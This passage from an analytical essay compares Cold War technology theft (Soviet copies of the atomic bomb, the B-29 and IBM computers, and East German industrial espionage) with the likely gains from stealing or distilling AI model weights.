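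These interests also affect which events become public. Even if developers detected distillation and weight theft equally well, the public would probably hear more about distillation. An American developer that reveals a distillation campaign presents itself as the victim of cheating and strengthens the case for controls on its competitors. If it reveals that its weights were stolen, it admits that it failed to protect its most valuable asset and may bring on regulation it wants to avoid.

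## What earlier technology theft gained

Historians have had time to study how Cold War thieves used the technology they stole, and East Germany's spies left records detailed enough for economists to measure the gain. Theft typically saved a few years, at a time when followers were several years behind the leaders. It helped most when the thief already had much of the skill needed to build the technology independently.

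### Three Soviet copies

| Technology | American original | Soviet copy | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic bomb | Tested July 1945 | Tested August 1949 | 4 years |
| B-29 bomber | First flew September 1942 | First flew May 1947, as the Tu-4 | 4 years 8 months |
| IBM System/360 computers | Announced April 1964 | In production about 1972 | About 8 years |

Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at the Los Alamos laboratory, gave Soviet intelligence a detailed description of the plutonium bomb in 1945, and the first Soviet bomb was a close copy. The historian David Holloway, in *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994), thought Soviet scientists could have built one by 1951 or 1952 without spies. By that estimate, spying saved them between one and a half and three years. A committee of the US Congress had estimated in 1951 that it saved them 18 months or more.

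The Soviet Union had the stolen design but still had to find uranium and build reactors to make plutonium, and its first production reactor started only in June 1948. Its physicists were also good enough to check the stolen figures and to design a bomb themselves. In 1951 they tested that bomb, which was lighter than the copy and about twice as powerful. The time saved by the theft may have mattered a great deal, because the Korean War began ten months after the first Soviet test.

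The Soviet Union built the Tu-4 bomber by copying the American B-29, and it did not depend on spies to do so. Three intact B-29s made emergency landings in the Soviet Far East in 1944 after raids on Japanese targets, and the Soviet Union kept them. Stalin ordered a copy in June 1945. Andrei Tupolev's engineers took one plane apart, flew another and kept the third for reference. The copy first flew 23 months after the order, hardly any faster than Boeing, whose first prototype had flown 25 months after it was ordered. The time saved by copying depends on how long Tupolev would have taken without a finished example. If he had needed twice as long as Boeing, copying saved a little over two years.

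Tupolev could copy the B-29 partly because Soviet factories had built American Wright engines under licence since the 1930s. But the copy was soon outdated. America's B-47 jet bomber first flew seven months after the Tu-4, and by 1951 Soviet-built jet fighters had driven the B-29 out of daylight raids over Korea.

In the late 1960s the Soviet Union and its allies decided to base a common family of computers on IBM's System/360, mainly for its software. Fred Brooks, who managed the development of IBM's operating system, later estimated that it had taken about 5,000 person-years. This software is the closest Cold War counterpart to a weights file, because anyone with a copy could run it on suitable hardware. But the hardware took years to build, and IBM had announced its next generation, System/370, before the first Soviet copies were in production.

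The Soviet version of System/370 followed in the late 1970s, again seven or eight years late, so the lag stayed roughly constant while the Soviets copied. A follower that starts copying when a product appears and needs seven years to finish will stay seven years behind if it does nothing else. But copying may not have caused the lag, because Soviet factories struggled to make reliable chips and disk drives, which would have held back original designs too.

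### What East German spying was worth

The best measurements come from East Germany, whose foreign intelligence service kept an electronic index of what its informants delivered. Glitz and Meyersson used this index in *Industrial Espionage and Productivity* (2020) to estimate how much the spying helped East German industry. Their 2017 working paper of the same title describes the method at length and gives somewhat different figures.

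The index covers 189,725 items from 2,968 informants between 1968 and 1989. Glitz and Meyersson used the items' keywords, such as "optics" or "IBM", to match 151,627 of them to 16 industrial sectors. About two-thirds of the matched items concerned computers and electronics. State companies could send the spies lists of what they wanted. In November 1986 the head of the optics maker Carl Zeiss Jena requested documents and samples of a one-megabit memory chip, and informants began delivering relevant material 18 months later.

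Glitz and Meyersson measured total factor productivity, which is how much a sector produces from a given amount of labour and capital. Their main equation is, in simplified form:

change in gap = ρ × (*S*/*Y*) + η × *P* − θ × gap + sector effect + year effect + error

The gap is the natural logarithm of the ratio of West German to East German productivity, and its change is measured over the next three years. *S* is the number of stolen items about the sector in the previous three years, *Y* is the sector's output in millions of euros, and *P* is the difference between the two countries in patent applications per unit of output, a stand-in for ordinary research. The sector effect removes lasting differences between sectors, and the year effect removes anything that affected all sectors at once. With both included, the equation measures whether the gap narrowed more after a sector had received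 unusually many secrets.

The working paper estimates ρ at −0.049, with a standard error of 0.013. An increase of one standard deviation (1.4 items per million euros of output) lowered the ratio of West to East German productivity by about 7% over three years. ITIF's *Cold War Productivity Gap Between East and West Germany* (2022) reports nearly the same effect from the published article.

The obvious objection is that the spies may have concentrated on sectors that were about to catch up anyway. Glitz and Meyersson therefore made two further estimates from changes that the spy chiefs had probably not planned around later productivity:

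- One used only the flow predicted from informants who were already active in 1970, and from the sectors they covered then. It gave −0.066.
- The other used the loss of productive informants, who may have retired, changed jobs or come close to exposure. It gave −0.121.

Both effects are larger than the original estimate, but not significantly. Glitz and Meyersson also checked whether East German spying predicted changes in the gap between West Germany and 18 other rich countries, which did not receive the secrets. They found no significant effect for those countries taken together.

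According to the published article, East Germany's productivity relative to West Germany's would have been 13.3% lower at the end of the Cold War without the spying. The earlier working paper put the effect at about 6%. By the working paper's figures, East Germany was at about 35% of the West German level in 1989, so a 13.3% reduction would have left it at about 30%.

East German productivity grew by about 1.5% a year in the average sector, so two decades of spying gained the equivalent of roughly four years of growth by the working paper's estimate and nine by the published one. Converting the percentages to years this way is crude, partly because the growth rate already includes the benefit of spying.

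The spying was also cheap. The American Economic Association's *Stealing trade secrets* (2020) estimates the return at roughly 10 billion euros a year. The working paper's estimate is 4.6 billion euros, which is still more than 200 times the intelligence service's reported operating budget of about 31 million marks in the late 1980s. However, that budget may leave out salaries and the cost of putting the secrets to use.

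Most of the secrets were worth little. Of the items they assessed, evaluators graded only 2.8% "very valuable", and these had by far the largest effect per item. Items graded average or valuable had no measurable effect, but those graded low also seemed to help, so the grades were an imperfect guide.

Some historians think the programme failed. Kristie Macrakis, who spent years studying the same files, argued that the secrecy of spying clashed with the openness that research needs. Zatlin's *Out of Sight* follows one of East Germany's most capable spies and questions how much the intelligence service contributed to the economy. Roughly speaking, the programme produced a large average return but failed in computing, the technology its leaders cared about most.

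### Distance from the leader, and the thief's own research

Stolen information helped most where East Germany was already close to West Germany. In the quarter of cases with the smallest gap, each item narrowed the gap six times as much as in the third quarter. In the quarter with the largest gap, the effect was too small to distinguish from zero. Glitz and Meyersson attribute this to absorptive capacity, meaning that engineers who nearly know how to do something can use the missing detail. The closest group probably also includes industries such as food and energy, where East Germany had little or nothing to catch up on, so the sixfold difference may not apply to a follower that really is behind.

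The Soviet Union had more trouble using what it stole. The Diplomat's *How Does Industrial Espionage Affect Economic Growth* (2017) notes that Soviet acquisitions often led to technical dead ends.

Theft saves less time when the thief is close behind the leader, but the thief can also make better use of what it takes. For stolen know-how, the second effect may be stronger, so a short gap does not necessarily make theft pointless. The second effect favours China over Russia.

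East German computing is a better test than the Soviet dates of whether copying keeps a follower behind. By 1970 East German engineers had acquired and reverse-engineered more than a dozen computers, including the IBM 360. No sector received more secrets over the next two decades, yet West Germany's productivity in computing rose from 4.8 times East Germany's in 1972 to 5.2 times in 1989. By the working paper's estimate, it would have reached 6.6 times without spying. Theft therefore slowed East Germany's relative decline but did not stop it. Meyersson told *Science*, in remarks reproduced by OODA Loop, that espionage was "a way to keep up" but not a strategy for leading the world.

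Theft also seems to have displaced East Germany's own research. Sectors that received more secrets later filed fewer patents. A one-standard-deviation increase in stolen items was associated with a drop in patenting equal to about half the average East German rate, though this estimate is uncertain because it covers only 16 sectors. In the working paper's simulation, an East Germany without spies would have done more of its own research, which would have made up for about a quarter of the productivity lost by not spying.

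The fall in research could do more damage than the simulation shows. The economists Wesley Cohen and Daniel Levinthal argued in 1989 that firms do research partly so that they can understand and use research done by others. A thief that cuts its own research therefore weakens the skills it needs to profit from the next theft.

### Later espionage against American companies

*Economic Espionage and Innovation Restrictions* (Kao and Tadepalli, 2026) studied 164 publicly known attempts to steal secrets from American companies. Of these, 126 succeeded and 129 were linked to China. Within five years, revenue and research spending at companies that lost secrets fell by about 40% relative to other firms in the same industry. Companies where the attempt failed had no such fall, which suggests that the theft itself did the damage, although thieves may have succeeded more often at badly run companies.

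The thieves' gains are harder to find. American exports in the affected industries fell by about 40% over ten years, but Kao and Tadepalli found no sign that China won a larger share of world markets. Chinese firms may have benefited in their home market, which export figures don't cover. Only 27 cases involved a suspect company with public accounts, too few to measure the gain directly.

The victims' losses were largest in industries that spend little on research. Kao and Tadepalli favor the explanation that in fast-moving industries new technology soon replaces whatever was stolen, though they accept that there are others. If they are right, a stolen AI product should lose its value unusually fast. But semiconductors, another fast-moving industry, were the most frequent target, so the thieves evidently thought such secrets were worth having.

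### Why complex weapons are hard to copy

In *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet*, Gilli and Gilli (2019) argue that copying the best weapons has become much harder over the past century. They contrast Imperial Germany, which quickly matched Britain's Dreadnought battleship before the First World War, with China, which has struggled to match America's F-22 stealth fighter despite global trade and more cyber espionage than any other country.

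In their account, copying is faster and cheaper than inventing only if the copier can acquire the necessary industrial base fairly easily and the inventor's know-how spreads. Complexity makes both less likely. A combat aircraft had hundreds of components in the 1930s and 300,000 in the 2010s, and the F-35 fighter runs on 5.6 million lines of code. With more parts, there are more ways for them to interfere with each other. Engineers know how to prevent this from experience and from their organisations' routines, and stolen drawings leave out most of that knowledge.

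Gilli and Gilli also ask why states would invent weapons, rather than wait for others to do so, if copying were easy. The same question applies to AI developers whose rivals catch up within months, but in their case the answer can't be that nobody is able to catch up.

Other scholars were less confident that complexity protects the leader. Michael Horowitz had warned that military technology might become "lootable" as it drew more on commercial products, and Horowitz and Pasandideh (2019) replied to Gilli and Gilli in the same journal, in *Correspondence*. The Diplomat's *From the Dreadnought to Modern Stealth* (2019) argues that governments need legal restrictions on the spread of technology because the technical barriers are too low, and that Gilli and Gilli say little about the arms trade. On this view, export controls rather than complexity caused some of China's delay.

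Gilli and Gilli's reply in The Diplomat, *China's Rise and Modern Military Technology* (2019), points out that China also lagged in jet engines and aerospace software. It notes that a 0.1% chance of engine failure is too high for a single-engine fighter. China has still advanced considerably. MITRE's *Arming the Eagle, Outpacing the Dragon* (2022) quotes a Pentagon report that places China at or near the frontier in many technologies, while listing the difficulty of copying among the limits on its strategy.

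### Whether model weights fit the argument

Unlike an aircraft blueprint, which leaves the thief to build the aircraft, a weights file is a finished product that runs on suitable chips. The developer has already done the complex work of making it, so Gilli and Gilli's argument gives little reason to think a stolen model would be hard to use.

The record of earlier technology theft applies much better to building the next model than to using the stolen one, because the weights leave out most of the developer's know-how. Gilli and Gilli (2019) write in *Is China's Cyberespionage a Military Game-Changer* that producing state-of-the-art weapons takes long and expensive trial and error, which theft can shorten only so far. A laboratory with only stolen weights faces much the same limit when it tries to build a successor.

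Copying a weights file may even teach the thief less than copying a bomber did, because duplicating a file doesn't require mastering any new technology. To build the Tu-4, Soviet factories had to master new materials, instruments and methods, and Tupolev used what they had learned in his own later aircraft.

Weights would therefore change who gains from theft. In the Cold War, a country far behind the leader gained little from stolen secrets because it couldn't apply them. Today, an intelligence agency in such a country could run a stolen model on a few servers, so Russia or Iran might gain more from stolen weights than the East German results suggest, at least for hacking or surveillance. For building later models, countries close to the leader would probably still gain more than those far behind, and China would gain most.

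### Where the comparison breaks down

In the Cold War cases, the benefits of theft took years to develop. Glitz and Meyersson measured effects over three years and found smaller ones over one year. Lyons (2026) told the US Senate that years can pass between a theft and the first product, and more years before the victim notices the competition. A copier who needed two years, as Tupolev did, would gain nothing from a released AI model that open-weight developers match in four to six months. This history suggests that a thief would gain more by stealing technology that stays ahead for longer, such as chip designs, or something it can use almost immediately.

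Weights are in the second group because copying them costs almost nothing. The Soviet Union built 847 Tu-4s, and each one needed metal, engines and factory time. Running another copy of a stolen model needs only more chips. This removes most of the delay that followed earlier thefts, so a state could probably benefit from stolen weights sooner than states benefited from those thefts.

Open release, by contrast, reduces the gain from stealing model weights. The United States published an official account of the atomic bomb project in August 1945, which the Soviet Union translated, but it left out how to build the bomb. No country gave away a working bomber that was only a few months behind the B-29. East Germany turned to spying largely because Western governments restricted the sale of advanced technology to the Eastern bloc. It gained so much from espionage because its main legal alternative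 was to do without the technology, whereas those without access to a frontier model's weights today can download a model that is nearly as good.

Glitz and Meyersson found that spying helped East German sectors by a similar amount whether they were relatively open to imports or almost closed. This is rough evidence against the idea that legal access makes theft less valuable, because if it did, spying should have helped most where foreign products were hardest to import. But an imported machine is a poor counterpart to an open-weight model, because the buyer had no easy way to make another machine, while a downloaded model can be copied as freely as a stolen one.
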